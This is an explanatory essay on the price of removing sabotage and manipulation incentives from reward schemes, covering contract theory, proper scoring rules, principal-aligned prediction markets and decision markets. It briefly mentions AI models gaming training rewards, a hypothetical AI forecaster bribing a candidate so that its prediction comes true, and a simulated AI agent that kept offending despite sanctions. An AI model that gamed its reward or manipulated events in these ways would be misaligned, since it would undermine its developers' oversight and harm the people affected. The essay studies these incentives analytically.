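# The Price of Removing Harmful Incentives from AI Reward Schemes

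## Harmful incentives, and what counts as the price of removing them

A reward scheme is a rule that determines what someone earns for what they do or for what happens afterwards. Wages, bonuses, bets and the scores that developers give AI systems during training are all reward schemes, and each can reward a harmful action more than the action its designer wanted. The designer can often change the scheme to remove this incentive, but doing so usually means giving something up. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much in a fair number of settings.

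Suppose a company asks an employee to forecast whether a product they work on will ship on time, and promises $100 if the forecast is right. The employee puts the chance of shipping on time at 80%, so forecasting "on time" is worth $80 on average. But the employee could also quietly break something, forecast a delay and collect the full $100. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) addresses this kind of case, where an in-house market on a product release may reward sabotage, much as a public market on terrorist attacks may reward terrorism.

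Something similar may have happened in Paris in April 2026. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a trader on Polymarket, a website for bets on real-world events, bet $119 that the city's temperature would pass the equivalent of 64°F on April 15. The sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a spike that no other station in the area did, and the trader made $21,398. The French weather service filed a complaint about tampering, and *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reported that bets on unexpected spikes had paid off twice that month. Police were still investigating when NPR ran the story. Because the bet paid out on the sensor's reading, somebody could have won it by heating the sensor, for instance with a hairdryer, without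 any change in the weather.

### The incentive constraint

In the first example, the company is the *principal*, the party that sets the rewards, and the employee is the *agent*, the party (a person or an AI system) that acts under them. A *harmful incentive* is a feature of a reward scheme that pays the agent more for an action the principal would reject than for the action the principal wants. It can be found by comparing *expected payments*, the averages of the possible payments weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the expected payment is $80 for honest work and $100 for sabotage. The *incentive constraint* requires that the wanted action pay the agent at least as much as any other, after subtracting each action's cost to the agent. The forecasting scheme falls $20 short of meeting it.

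One way to remove the incentive to sabotage is to pay a bonus *b* for shipping on time, whatever the employee forecast. The employee then expects 0.8 × (100 + *b*) dollars from honest work and still gets $100 from sabotage, so the constraint holds once *b* reaches $25. With that bonus, the company's expected payment for honest work rises from $80 to $100. The $20 increase is the *price* of removing the harmful incentive, which is what the principal gives up compared with the best scheme that leaves the incentive in place. This comparison assumes that the employee would not have sabotaged the product under the old scheme. If the employee would have, the company would have paid $100 and lost the release as well, so the bonus would not increase its expected payment.

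The $25 bonus also depends on the employee's figure being 80%. If it were 50%, the bonus would have to be $100. The company doesn't know which figure is right, because that is the figure it was asking for.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the general model. The agent picks an action *i*, which costs him *c*ᵢ and leads to outcome *j* with probability *q*ᵢⱼ. The principal sees only the outcome, so her payments *t*ⱼ can depend only on that. The expected payment for action *i* is *T*ᵢ = Σⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ*t*ⱼ, and the incentive constraint for that action is *T*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ ≥ *T*ₖ − *c*ₖ for every other action *k*. Models of this kind usually add *limited liability*, a floor on payments, which bounds penalties. When the floor is zero, "the agent can never be fined" (*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, 2026). *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*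 (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) uses linear programming to find the cheapest payments that secure a given action, minimising *T*ᵢ subject to these constraints.

Dütting and colleagues work through a case with three actions:

| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of outcome worth 0 | Chance of outcome worth 1 | Chance of outcome worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
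| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The principal does best by paying 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise. On average, high effort then earns the agent 2.5 at a cost of 2, and moderate effort earns him 1.5 at a cost of 1. Both leave him 0.5, so the constraint only just holds, and the model assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. High effort produces 6 on average, of which the principal keeps 3.5.

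### Agency rents

The agent in that example ends up with 0.5 more than his effort cost him. Economists call this surplus an *agency rent*, and they studied it long before anyone worried about AI systems gaming their rewards. It is similar to the price of removing harmful incentives, because the principal pays the extra 0.5 only so that the agent won't gain more from a worse action.

The rent comes from the combination of the hidden action and the floor on payments. Without the floor, the principal could fine the agent 0.5 after the outcome worth 1 and pay him 2.5 after the outcome worth 7. High effort would still be his best choice, but his surplus would be zero and she would keep 4. In the terms of *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, the principal can set payments without a floor so that the agent barely prefers the wanted action and barely accepts the job, but with a floor only the first constraint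 binds.

Competition can't bid the rent away in this model, because an agent who offered to work for less than 3 would, once hired, prefer moderate effort. It can still matter by limiting how opaque or complex agents make their work. In *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents*, Biais and Landier let agents choose how opaque their technology is, and ask whether rivalry with older agents who earn low rents restrains the young ones. In *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents*, they model agents who take up complex skills because complex tasks carry larger rents. Competition restrains these agents only partly, because young agents are easier to motivate, which makes the old imperfect substitutes for them.

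A rent still differs slightly from the price, because it measures the agent's gain rather than the principal's loss. If the principal has to pay an inspector's wages or go without a forecast, the principal loses something that the agent doesn't gain.

Removing a harmful incentive isn't always worth the price, either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the model to systems in which one AI model hands subtasks to others, and illustrates it with a gold mine. A find is worth $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the large one from 1/3 to 2/3. The miner values a wage *w* at √*w*, and the effort of hard work subtracts 10 from that value. The paper puts the necessary bonus for a large find at $100, which would raise the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. But on the payoffs it lists,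 $100 is too little. The miner values that bonus at 10, and hard work raises his chance of getting it by only 1/3, so he gains about 3.3 for an effort of 10. The bonus has to be $900, which leaves the owner an expected profit of $900, less than the $1,000 expected if the miner shirks.

### Removing an incentive, blocking an action, changing what an agent wants

NPR reported that, after the Paris bet, Polymarket began using a sensor at Le Bourget airport to settle its bets on Paris. This didn't change the incentive, since heating the new sensor would be just as profitable. If the new sensor is harder to reach, the move helps by *blocking an action*, which reduces the opportunity for harm without changing the payoff. *Removing an incentive* means that harm is no longer rewarded, even though the agent can still do it. A principal might also try to *change what the agent wants*, so that harm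 no longer attracts it even when it is possible and profitable.

Incentives work only through what an agent already wants. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, argues that AI agents can respond to incentives because they already pursue goals, and incentives change the relative advantages and drawbacks of the ways to reach them. That is plausible, but the incentive has to bear on those goals. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) uses economic terms to make this point, stating that an incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has zero elasticity, meaning that changing it does not change the agent's behaviour.

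*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) gives an example from a simulated society of AI agents with sanctions for crimes. Of 57 sanctions, 54 fell on one agent, Anchor, which carried on offending. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than something to avoid. This is nearly a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often sanctions fail, but it does show how a penalty that looks adequate can leave the incentive constraint unmet, because the constraint has to hold under the agent's own valuation.

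In training, removing an incentive is not clearly distinct from changing a model's goals. Developers use the reward to shape the model itself, so removing a harmful incentive from it may also change what the finished model pursues.

### What the principal gives up

The price of removing a harmful incentive is easiest to measure when it is paid in money. The $20 in the forecasting example is such a price, and the price is also in money in most of the exact results from mechanism design, the branch of economics about designing rules for self-interested participants.

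The principal can also inspect the agent instead of paying him more. In *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024), Ezra, Leonardi and Russo let the principal inspect the agent's actions at a cost and withhold payment if she catches him not doing what they agreed. In the three-action example, an inspection that always revealed the action would let her pay 2 for high effort instead of 2.5, so it would be worthwhile if it cost less than 0.5. A scheme with low payments may therefore not be cheaper overall, because the principal may be spending the difference on inspection.

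Removing a harmful incentive can also weaken the incentive to gather information, a loss that is less visible than extra spending. If the company pays the forecasting employee $80 for a correct forecast plus $20 if the product ships on time, honest work and sabotage both earn $80. The constraint holds, and the company spends no more than it did at the start. But the reward for being right is smaller, so the employee has less reason to investigate before answering. Under a flat fee, neither sabotage nor a careful forecast earns anything extra.

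Finally, removing a harmful incentive can reduce task performance. A developer who drops an easily gamed test from a training reward may get a model that is worse at whatever the test did measure. AI researchers count such losses as part of the *alignment tax*. Performance, information and oversight matter more in AI training than in employment because a training reward is a number, which a developer can increase without spending money.

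Economists had a comparable list by 1976. According to TheoryHub's *agency costs*, Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding (guarantees of good conduct) and the residual loss from any remaining divergence of interests.

### Comparing prices

Even when all costs are in the same unit, which of two schemes is cheaper can depend on how cost is measured. Suppose a principal pays agents $50 each per round of work, under a scheme that makes a harmful shortcut profitable. She can remove the incentive either by hiring an inspector for $150 a round, however many agents there are, or by paying each agent an extra $25 a round for work done without the shortcut. Nine out of ten rounds have 2 agents, and the other one has 20.

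| Measure of the price | Inspector | Bonus | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost, worst round | $150 | $500 | Inspector |
| Extra cost, average round | $150 | $95 | Bonus |
| Extra cost per agent, worst round | $75 | $25 | Bonus |
| Total cost as a multiple of the original, worst round | 2.5 | 1.5 | Bonus |

The inspector does best on one of the four lines, the one a principal would care about if a $500 overrun would ruin her. The worst round also differs between lines. The bonus's total is worst in the round with 20 agents, while the inspector's per-agent figure and multiple are worst in the round with 2.

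A price expressed as a difference depends on the scale of the problem, which is why, as Dütting and colleagues note, additive measures need a stated range. A ratio has no units, but it becomes very large when the original cost is close to zero.

Worst-case figures also need careful interpretation, because the worst case may be unusual. In the three-action example, the principal might insist on a *linear contract*, which gives the agent a fixed share of whatever the outcome is worth. The best linear contract earns her 3, compared with 3.5 for the best contract of any kind, a ratio of about 1.17. Across all settings with three actions, the worst-case ratio is 3, but reaching it requires a specially constructed family of cases in which rewards and costs grow exponentially from one action to the next. The bound is correct, and a principal who knows nothing about her setting can't rule it out,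 but it doesn't predict how much she will lose.

### Growth with the number of agents

Many results on the price describe how it grows with the number of agents, *n*, rather than its amount in dollars. The inspector's $150 is *constant*. The bonus costs 25*n* dollars, which is *linear*, so doubling the number of agents doubles the cost. Growth is *quadratic* when the extra payment to each agent must rise in proportion to the size of the group, as can happen when each agent's conduct is harder to observe in a larger group. For example, a bonus of $5 to each agent for every member of the team costs 5*n*² dollars in total. With 2 agents that is $20, the least expensive of the three arrangements, but with 20 agents it is $2,000, the most expensive.

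The notation Θ(*n*), read "theta of *n*", means linear growth, ignoring constant factors. A cost *f*(*n*) is Θ(*n*) if some positive numbers *a* and *b* satisfy *a*·*n* ≤ *f*(*n*) ≤ *b*·*n* for every sufficiently large *n*. A constant cost is Θ(1), and a quadratic cost is Θ(*n*²). Because *a* and *b* can be any positive numbers, costs of one cent per agent and a million dollars per agent are both Θ(*n*). The bounds only have to hold for large *n*, so the notation describes how costs grow in large groups but gives almost no information about costs in small ones.

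It also matters whether the price is measured as an added amount or as a ratio. The $25 bonus adds an amount that grows linearly in *n*, but it always multiplies the principal's bill by 1.5, so its price as a ratio is Θ(1). The main result of Shi and colleagues is that, with *n* agents, a prediction mechanism that never rewards undesirable actions costs, in the worst case, Θ(*n*) times as much as an ordinary one that may reward them. The safe mechanism's total bill then grows linearly if the ordinary one costs the same for any number of agents, and quadratically if the ordinary one pays each agent a fixed amount.

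## Rewards for prediction that never pay for sabotage

The theorem of Shi and colleagues concerns payments that must make honest forecasting worthwhile without ever making it worthwhile to worsen the event. For a single forecaster, ruling out the incentive for sabotage can roughly double the cost. With many forecasters it can cost far more, because each one who could do damage needs a separate incentive not to.

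### Paying for an honest probability

The company that offered its employee $100 for a correct yes-or-no forecast would learn only whether the employee thought the product would probably ship on time. To learn that the employee puts the chance at 80%, the company has to ask for a probability, but the obvious way to pay for one rewards exaggeration. Suppose the employee reports a probability *r* and receives *r* if the product ships on time and 1 − *r* if it doesn't, where 1 might stand for $100. An employee who believes the chance is 80% expects to receive 0.2 + 0.6*r*. This is highest at *r* = 1, so the employee claims to be certain.

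A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a forecast under which reporting one's true belief maximises expected pay. The classic example is the quadratic rule that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. One version pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *r* then expects

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *r*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* = *p*. An employee who believes the probability is 80% but reports 100% loses 0.04 on average.

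The expected pay of a truthful forecaster with belief *p* is usually written *G*(*p*). For the Brier payment, *G*(*p*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), a shallow bowl that equals 1 at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 and 0.75 at *p* = 0.5. Every proper scoring rule has a convex *G*, meaning one that never bends downwards, and every convex *G* yields a proper scoring rule. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives a short proof. For any fixed report, expected pay is a straight line in *p*. A truthful forecaster always gets the highest of these lines, so *G* is their upper edge, which is convex. Conversely, given a convex curve *G*, we can set the payments for report *r* to the heights, at *p* = 1 and *p* = 0, of the line that touches the curve at *r*. This line never rises above the curve, so no report has higher expected pay than the truthful one. With two outcomes, *Learning to Incentivize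 Information Acquisition* (2023) gives these payments as *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the event happens and *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*) if it doesn't, where *G*′ is the slope of *G*.

The curve also determines how much a forecaster gains by investigating. Under the Brier payment, someone who starts at 50% and then learns the answer raises their expected payment from 0.75 to 1. A more sharply curved *G* would reward the same discovery more, and a straight *G* wouldn't reward it at all.

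### What sabotage pays, and the bonus that offsets it

Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) point out in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* that Brier implicitly assumed forecasters could not influence the event they predicted, which in his case was tomorrow's weather. That assumption was reasonable for the weather, though not for the reading of a thermometer that someone can heat, and it is plainly false for an employee forecasting their own project.

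Once the forecaster can change *p*, the shape of *G* can reward sabotage. Under the Brier payment, moving the event's probability from 0.5 to 0 raises expected pay from 0.75 to 1. Moving it from 0.5 to 1 would earn just as much, but breaking a product is usually easier than finishing it.

The company can offset this with a bonus *b* for shipping on time, as it did with the yes-or-no forecast. Expected pay becomes *G*(*p*) + *bp*, and its slope is 2*p* − 1 + *b*. If *b* is 1, the slope is never negative, so making the product less likely to ship on time never increases the employee's pay. With any smaller bonus, sabotage is profitable at some values of *p*. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so it doesn't affect honesty. It also leaves the curvature of *G* unchanged, so the employee still gains 0.25 by finding out the answer.

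The price is the expected bonus, *p*, so at 80% the company's expected payment rises from 0.84 to 1.64. The company can't recover this money with a flat deduction, even though one would leave incentives unchanged, because payments can't go below zero and an employee who reports 100% and turns out to be wrong already receives nothing. As with agency rents, this floor on payments makes the wanted behaviour expensive.

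If the company has a fixed maximum payment as well as a floor, removing the incentive to sabotage also weakens the incentive to learn the answer. Brier payments lie between 0 and 1, but with the bonus they can reach 2. Halving all payments restores the old maximum but also halves the gain from learning the answer, from 0.25 to 0.125. A cleverer formula can't avoid this loss. The slope of *G* at a given report is the payment if the event happens minus the payment if it doesn't, so with payments between 0 and 1 the slope can range from −1 to 1. Removing the incentive to sabotage rules out negative slopes. For a forecaster who starts at 50% and can learn the answer, this reduces the largest possible gain from 0.5 to 0.25.

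### Paying many forecasters for improvements

A principal who consults several people could pay each of them by a proper scoring rule, but she would often pay repeatedly for the same information. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) gives an example with three forecasters. The first two have the same information, and the third has different information. Each alone would estimate a 70% chance of the event, but their combined information supports 90%, and the event happens.

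The alternative is a *market scoring rule*, a design by the economist Robin Hanson. There is a current estimate, which anyone can change, and each person who changes it receives the score of the new estimate minus the score of the old one. With Brier payments and an initial estimate of 50%, the two methods compare as follows in Conitzer's example, if the third forecaster can work out what the others knew:

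| Forecaster | Pay for improving on the initial 50% | Pay for improving on the last report |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Second, with the same information | 0.16 | 0 |
| Third, with different information | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Under the market scoring rule, each person receives the score of their report minus the score of the previous one. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total payment is the final report's score minus the initial estimate's score. With an initial estimate of 50%, the principal never pays more than 0.25 in total, however many people take part.

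This limits the total payout, but it doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Conitzer describes two agents who each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and predict whether the digits match. Their two digits together determine the answer, but each agent alone still believes the probability is 50%, so neither moves the estimate. An agent who expects another turn may also misreport to mislead others and profit from correcting them later.

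The market scoring rule is also easy to exploit by sabotage. If the last report was *q*, and the next agent secretly changes the true probability to *p* and then reports *p*, that agent expects to earn (*p* − *q*)². Deducting the previous report's score doesn't weaken the incentive to report honestly, because the agent can't change that report, but it does reward the agent for changing the event to make that report wrong.

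With a bonus *b* for the good event, the agent's expected reward is (*p* − *q*)² + *bp*. The slope in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*) + *b*, which is lowest at *p* = 0, so the bonus must be at least 2*q* to make lowering *p* unprofitable at every *p*. The agent's incentive after it reports gives the same minimum. Before the bonus, an agent that lowers the estimate from *q* to *r* receives 2(*q* − *r*) more if the event fails than if it happens, and this difference is largest, at 2*q*, when the agent reports zero.

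A bonus for one agent does not change what another would gain by breaking the product, so every agent able to sabotage it needs a separate bonus. Suppose the true probability is 80%, the first agent raises the estimate from 50% to 80%, and all the others confirm it. The scoring payments average 0.09 in total, however many agents there are. The first agent needs a bonus of 1 and each later agent needs 1.6, so the expected bonuses total 12.32 for ten agents and 127.52 for a hundred, and most of that money goes to agents who did not change the estimate.

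This calculation illustrates the growth but is not the published proof. It covers only one scoring rule with one kind of bonus, so another scheme might be cheaper.

### The overpayment theorem

Shi and colleagues answer that question for prediction mechanisms in general. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives agents no incentive to take undesirable actions. In their setting, as *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes it, the principal prefers some states of the world to others, but she only observes which state occurs and makes payments. She doesn't use the forecasts to choose between actions. Doing so would create further incentives to misreport.

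They characterise all the principal-aligned proper scoring rules. With two outcomes, the definition implies that *G* must never fall as the good outcome becomes more likely. The bonus of 1 was designed to meet this condition. They then prove the "overpayment" result, roughly that making a mechanism principal-aligned multiplies the principal's bill by Θ(*n*) in the worst case, where *n* is the number of agents. Di and colleagues describe the mechanism as a sequence of scoring rules with a subsidy linear in *n*.

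The factor of *n* depends on what the principal would otherwise have used. If she was already paying each forecaster separately by the Brier rule, a bonus of 1 for each would roughly double her expected payment per person at 80%, from 0.84 to 1.64, however many people there were. Compared with a market scoring rule, whose total payment stays bounded, the same bonuses multiply the cost by a factor that grows with *n*. Much of the overpayment therefore arises because the principal can no longer pay a large group for its information alone.

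Shi and colleagues extend the model to allow uncertainty about the principal's utility (how much each outcome is worth to her) and restrictions on what agents can do. Both extensions matter in practice because a company may not know exactly what a delay would cost it, and few employees can cause every kind of delay. With these extensions, the set of principal-aligned rules becomes richer, but a similar overpayment result holds.

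### Outcomes the principal ranks equally

When there are more than two outcomes, alignment can also lose information that no bonus will recover. Suppose the product can ship on time, ship late because of a supplier, or ship late because of a software fault. The company dislikes the two delays equally but still wants to know which is more likely.

A quadratic rule for several outcomes pays twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. A truthful forecaster's expected pay is then the sum of the squares of the true probabilities. If these are 60% for on time and 20% for each of the two kinds of delay, the expected pay is 0.44. An employee who could ensure that any delay came from the software, without changing the chance of a delay, would raise the expected pay to 0.52.

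That change alone doesn't hurt the company, but the employee would still profit from combining it with a little damage. Lowering the chance of shipping on time to 59%, with software causing all the delays, gives an expected reward of 0.516. With a bonus of 1 for shipping on time, the damage would reduce the employee's gain by only 0.01. For any larger bonus, the combined change would still be profitable if the damage were small enough.

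The only complete remedy is to stop rewarding the employee for making the cause of a delay predictable. Expected pay must then depend only on the principal's expected utility, and must not fall as that utility rises. Two beliefs that are equally good for the principal must earn the same, even if they disagree completely about the cause. The employee therefore has no financial reason to find out the right cause or to avoid naming the wrong one. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, find the same restriction when a forecaster also recommends an action. A principal who wants good recommendations can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about the rest of its outcome distribution.

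Restricting what agents can do helps here. Suppose the employee can make a delay more likely but can't affect its cause, so the two kinds of delay stay in the same proportion. A bonus of 2 for shipping on time is then enough to make sabotage unprofitable at every starting probability, and the employee still earns more by forecasting the cause honestly. If the company can block one kind of interference, it may be able to keep information it would otherwise have to give up.

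### Whether every forecaster needs the full bonus

The linear growth depends on every forecaster being able to damage the event, and many can't. Conitzer suggests dividing participants into people who have relevant facts and people who are good at turning facts into probabilities, such as a retired campaign worker who has lost access to the candidate's staff but can judge what news about the staff implies. If only the insiders can sabotage the campaign, the number of bonuses depends on the number of insiders, and the principal can consult as many retired experts as she likes under an ordinary market scoring rule.

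If she excludes all insiders, she loses what they know. Chakraborty and Das note in *Trading On A Rigged Game* that traders sometimes have better information about an outcome because they can affect it. For example, a software engineer knows whether a release will be late partly because the engineer could delay it.

A reply in the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* argues that an AI forecaster can, by default, only make predictions. It concedes that one able to influence the world could make its own predictions more accurate, for instance by bribing a candidate to drop out and then betting on the opponent. Making AI forecasters compete for a fixed sum would limit the total payout without removing that incentive. Even a system that only forecasts can sometimes affect the event through its forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives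 the example of a prediction of high inflation that leads people to buy early.

An agent may also stand to lose enough from sabotage to be deterred without any bonus. Under the market scoring rule with Brier payments, an agent can gain at most *q*² by causing the event to fail, or 0.64 when the last report was 80%. If 1 stands for $100, an employee who expects to lose more than $64 from being found out has no reason to sabotage the product. Di and colleagues model such outside losses with two employees who decide each week how hard to work on a project and also trade on whether it will succeed. When effort carries a net cost or a net reward within a certain range, the employees report honestly and choose the same effort as they would without the market. When effort has neither a net cost nor a net reward, the market can change both their reports and their effort. Honest reporting doesn't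 imply hard work, though, because these employees loaf with or without the market if effort has a net cost.

Even for a forecaster who could sabotage the event freely, 2*q* is a worst-case figure. An agent who agrees with the last report needs a bonus of only *q*. The rest covers agents who privately know that the event is less likely than the last report implies. Suppose the last report was 80%, but the agent knows that the true chance is 10%. Reducing it to zero would raise the agent's scoring payment by 0.15 and cost the agent only a tenth of the bonus, so the bonus has to be 1.5. That is nearly twice the 0.8 needed for an agent who agrees with the report, and it protects an event that was already very likely to fail. The principal may reasonably decide to leave the small incentive for sabotage in place, though her scheme would then sometimes pay for sabotage.

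Using fewer forecasters is the simplest way to save money. In the example where the first agent raised the estimate to 80% and the rest confirmed it, everyone after the first cost an expected 1.28 in bonuses and contributed nothing. But the principal doesn't know in advance who will contribute. In Conitzer's example, stopping after two people would have left the estimate at 70% instead of 90%.

Another possibility is to limit how far each person can move the estimate. Di and colleagues describe a proposal by Huang and Shoham to reduce manipulation with trade limits, and observe that such limits can also interfere with learning what agents believe. In the illustration, if nobody can lower the estimate by more than 0.05, nobody can earn more than 0.1 extra from failure, so the bonus can fall from 1.6 to 0.1. But an engineer who knows that the product can't ship on time can then lower an estimate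 of 80% only to 75%. Dividing every payment by *n* would also keep the total bill from growing, but each agent would have only 1/*n* as much reason to find anything out.

With ten agents and 1 standing for $100, the bonuses in the example come to $1,540 if the product ships, while the scoring payments alone can't exceed $25. The bonuses are many times larger, but they are still a small price for protecting a release worth a million dollars. The company may not need extra money, because it can replace part of each employee's fixed salary with a bonus for shipping on time that is worth the same on average. This makes room for the deduction that the floor on forecasting payments ruled out. It works less well if employees dislike risk or think the product is unlikely to ship, since they would then want compensation for accepting the change.

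### Markets whose traders decide the outcome

A company that runs a prediction market without such bonuses won't necessarily see its projects fail, because some traders gain from success. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, gave what they believed to be the first formal analysis of this. In their model, traders start with different opinions about whether a project will meet its deadline, and each can spend effort to help or hinder it. Optimists bet on success and then help the project, while pessimists do the opposite.

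These efforts partly cancel, so the traders waste some of their effort, but they usually don't cancel exactly. With two equally risk-averse traders, the net effect is harmful when the market price puts the chance of success above 50% and helpful when it is below. This happens because effort in this model shifts the logarithm of the odds, and a given shift changes a probability most when it is near 50%. If the project will probably succeed, the pessimist's belief is closer to 50%, so the pessimist sees more effect from each unit of effort and makes more of it. A company with a promising project would therefore do itself some damage by opening this market, though it would also learn more about the project's chances. This result assumes that helping and hindering are equally easy, and where sabotage is easier the balance would presumably be worse.

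Chakraborty and Das study a different harm, in which traders produce a false outcome together. In their model, two traders, Alice and Bob, each have some private information. They trade one after the other under a market scoring rule, then each votes, and the average of the votes decides the outcome. The model resembles an experiment in which students traded on how students would rate their instructors. It also resembles the betting platform Augur, where people can bet on events whose outcomes they report.

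Bob may fail to trade, in which case he votes honestly. If this is likely enough, Alice has to predict his honest vote, and her price reflects what she expects to happen. If it is less likely, they collude without needing to communicate. Under the quadratic rule, Alice moves the price from 50% to 75% or 25%, Bob moves it the rest of the way to 100% or 0%, and both vote to match. Together they take the most the market can pay out, and Alice gets three quarters of it.

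The informative result requires Bob to be absent nearly all the time. In one case under the quadratic rule, the probability that he stays out of the market must be above about 95%. In two worked examples under a logarithmic rule, the thresholds are 83% and 96%. The two traders control the whole outcome in these examples, and Chakraborty and Das expect weaker incentives where each person has only a small effect. A bonus for the good outcome would not help with instructor ratings, because the organiser wants honest votes, not high ones. The principal-aligned condition protects a principal who prefers one result to another, whereas this organiser only wants the result to be genuine.

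### How much sabotage there is

The blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* argues that successful sabotage for trading profit seldom happens even on stock markets, where far more money can be made. The commission on the September 11 attacks looked for trades by people who knew of the attacks beforehand and found none. The closest cases the post identifies to sabotage of a firm are ransomware and data-theft attacks by people who had first sold the firm's stock. It concludes that sabotage seems limited to individuals who can trade with their own money, do the harm personally and feel fairly safe from detection. The suspected tampering in Paris would fit that description closely, as would much of what an employee could do to a project, so the argument is more reassuring about terrorism than about product releases.

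*Corporate prediction markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2010) found that markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company were relatively efficient, despite thin trading and the possibility of ulterior motives. This is good evidence that such markets produce useful forecasts, but weaker evidence that nobody interferes with the projects, because a market that forecasts a delay is still correct if an employee bet on the delay and then caused it.

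Successful saboteurs also have good reason to hide what they did, so there are probably more cases than we know about. *What are prediction markets?* discusses Jontay Porter, a professional basketball player linked to bets on his own games. According to the post, his associates placed so many bets that the betting site noticed and warned the league. The post infers that many other athletes do the same without being noticed, which is possible but doesn't follow from one case.

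Bonuses can rarely solve the problem on public platforms, because traders bet against one another and usually nobody both has a stake in the event and sets the payments. Northeastern University's *Elections, death, war* quotes the professor Chad Lee-Stronach on the moral hazard of bets that may give people an incentive to bring events about. Regulators and operators of such markets mostly have to block actions instead, by barring insiders, protecting the data that settle the bets or refusing to list some events.

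The possibility of manipulation can harm a company's decisions even if nobody acts on it. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made too little use of the information in market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone also led them to choose worse policies when there was no manipulation. A company that pays for a principal-aligned scheme may recover part of the cost through better decisions, if the scheme makes managers confident that the forecasters had nothing to gain from interfering.

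## Rewards for advice: keeping a forecaster from steering the decision

A forecaster who can't change the product can still cause harm if the company acts on the forecast. Suppose the company is choosing between two designs and asks a consultant how likely each is to ship on time. The consultant knows that design A has a 50% chance and design B has a 25% chance. The company will build whichever design gets the higher forecast and use the Brier rule to pay the consultant for that design's forecast.

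If the consultant is honest, the company builds A and the consultant expects to earn 0.75. If the consultant claims that A has only a 20% chance, the company builds B, and the consultant earns 0.8125 on average by honestly forecasting 25% for B. B is the worse design, but its result is easier to predict. If a reward of 1 is worth $100 and shipping on time is worth $1 million, the lie earns the consultant an extra $6.25 and costs the company $250,000 on average. The lie is also safe, because nobody will find out how A would have done.

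The company could ask for a single forecast instead of one for each option, but that can be worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the predictor forecasts 90%, these patients get the care, their risk falls to 20%, and the forecast is badly wrong. The most accurate forecast it can give is exactly 70%, which leaves them untreated. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning that the forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Asking for the risk both with and without the extra care removes this problem but brings back the consultant's problem. The predictor can forecast a 90% risk without the care and an even higher risk with it, and the hospital will again withhold the care.

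### What a definite choice rules out

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem in 2010, using the same two probabilities and a logarithmic score. They proved that if the principal always picks one action outright, no payment rule can strictly reward honesty about every action, since the payment can't depend on what an untried action would have done.

A principal may need only the best action and an honest forecast for it. Othman and Sandholm found a rule that secures both when there is one forecaster and two outcomes. It pays 2*r* − *r*² if the chosen action succeeds and −*r*² if it fails, where *r* is the reported chance of success. This is the Brier payment plus a bonus of 1 for success, minus a flat 1, so the bonus that made sabotage unprofitable also makes steering unprofitable. Without the flat deduction, the consultant expects 1.25 if the company builds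 A and 1.0625 if it builds B. The company's expected payment for honest advice rises from $75 to $125.

That bonus requires the company to say which outcome it prefers. This is easy for a shipping date but much harder when there are many outcomes and the company can't put a value on each. Hudson writes that Othman and Sandholm's results imply that no *symmetric* rule, one that treats all outcomes alike, can reliably get a single forecaster to reveal the best action.

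*Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, by Chen and Kash (2011), extended the analysis to any number of outcomes and any way of choosing an action, including random choice. They found the form that every proper payment rule must take. The forecaster's expected pay can't depend on reports about actions that have no chance of being taken. For every other action, the part of the payment that varies with the action and its outcome must be divided by the probability of taking that action.

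The problem is harder with several forecasters. Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which the principal runs one prediction market for each action, picks an action and cancels the other markets. Chen, Kash and colleagues' *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* gives the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The markets put the chance of finishing on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the manager hires B, the trader earns nothing, because the trader agrees with B's figure. The trader does better by raising A's figure to 70% and pushing B's below that, so that the manager hires A and the trader profits from correcting A's figure.

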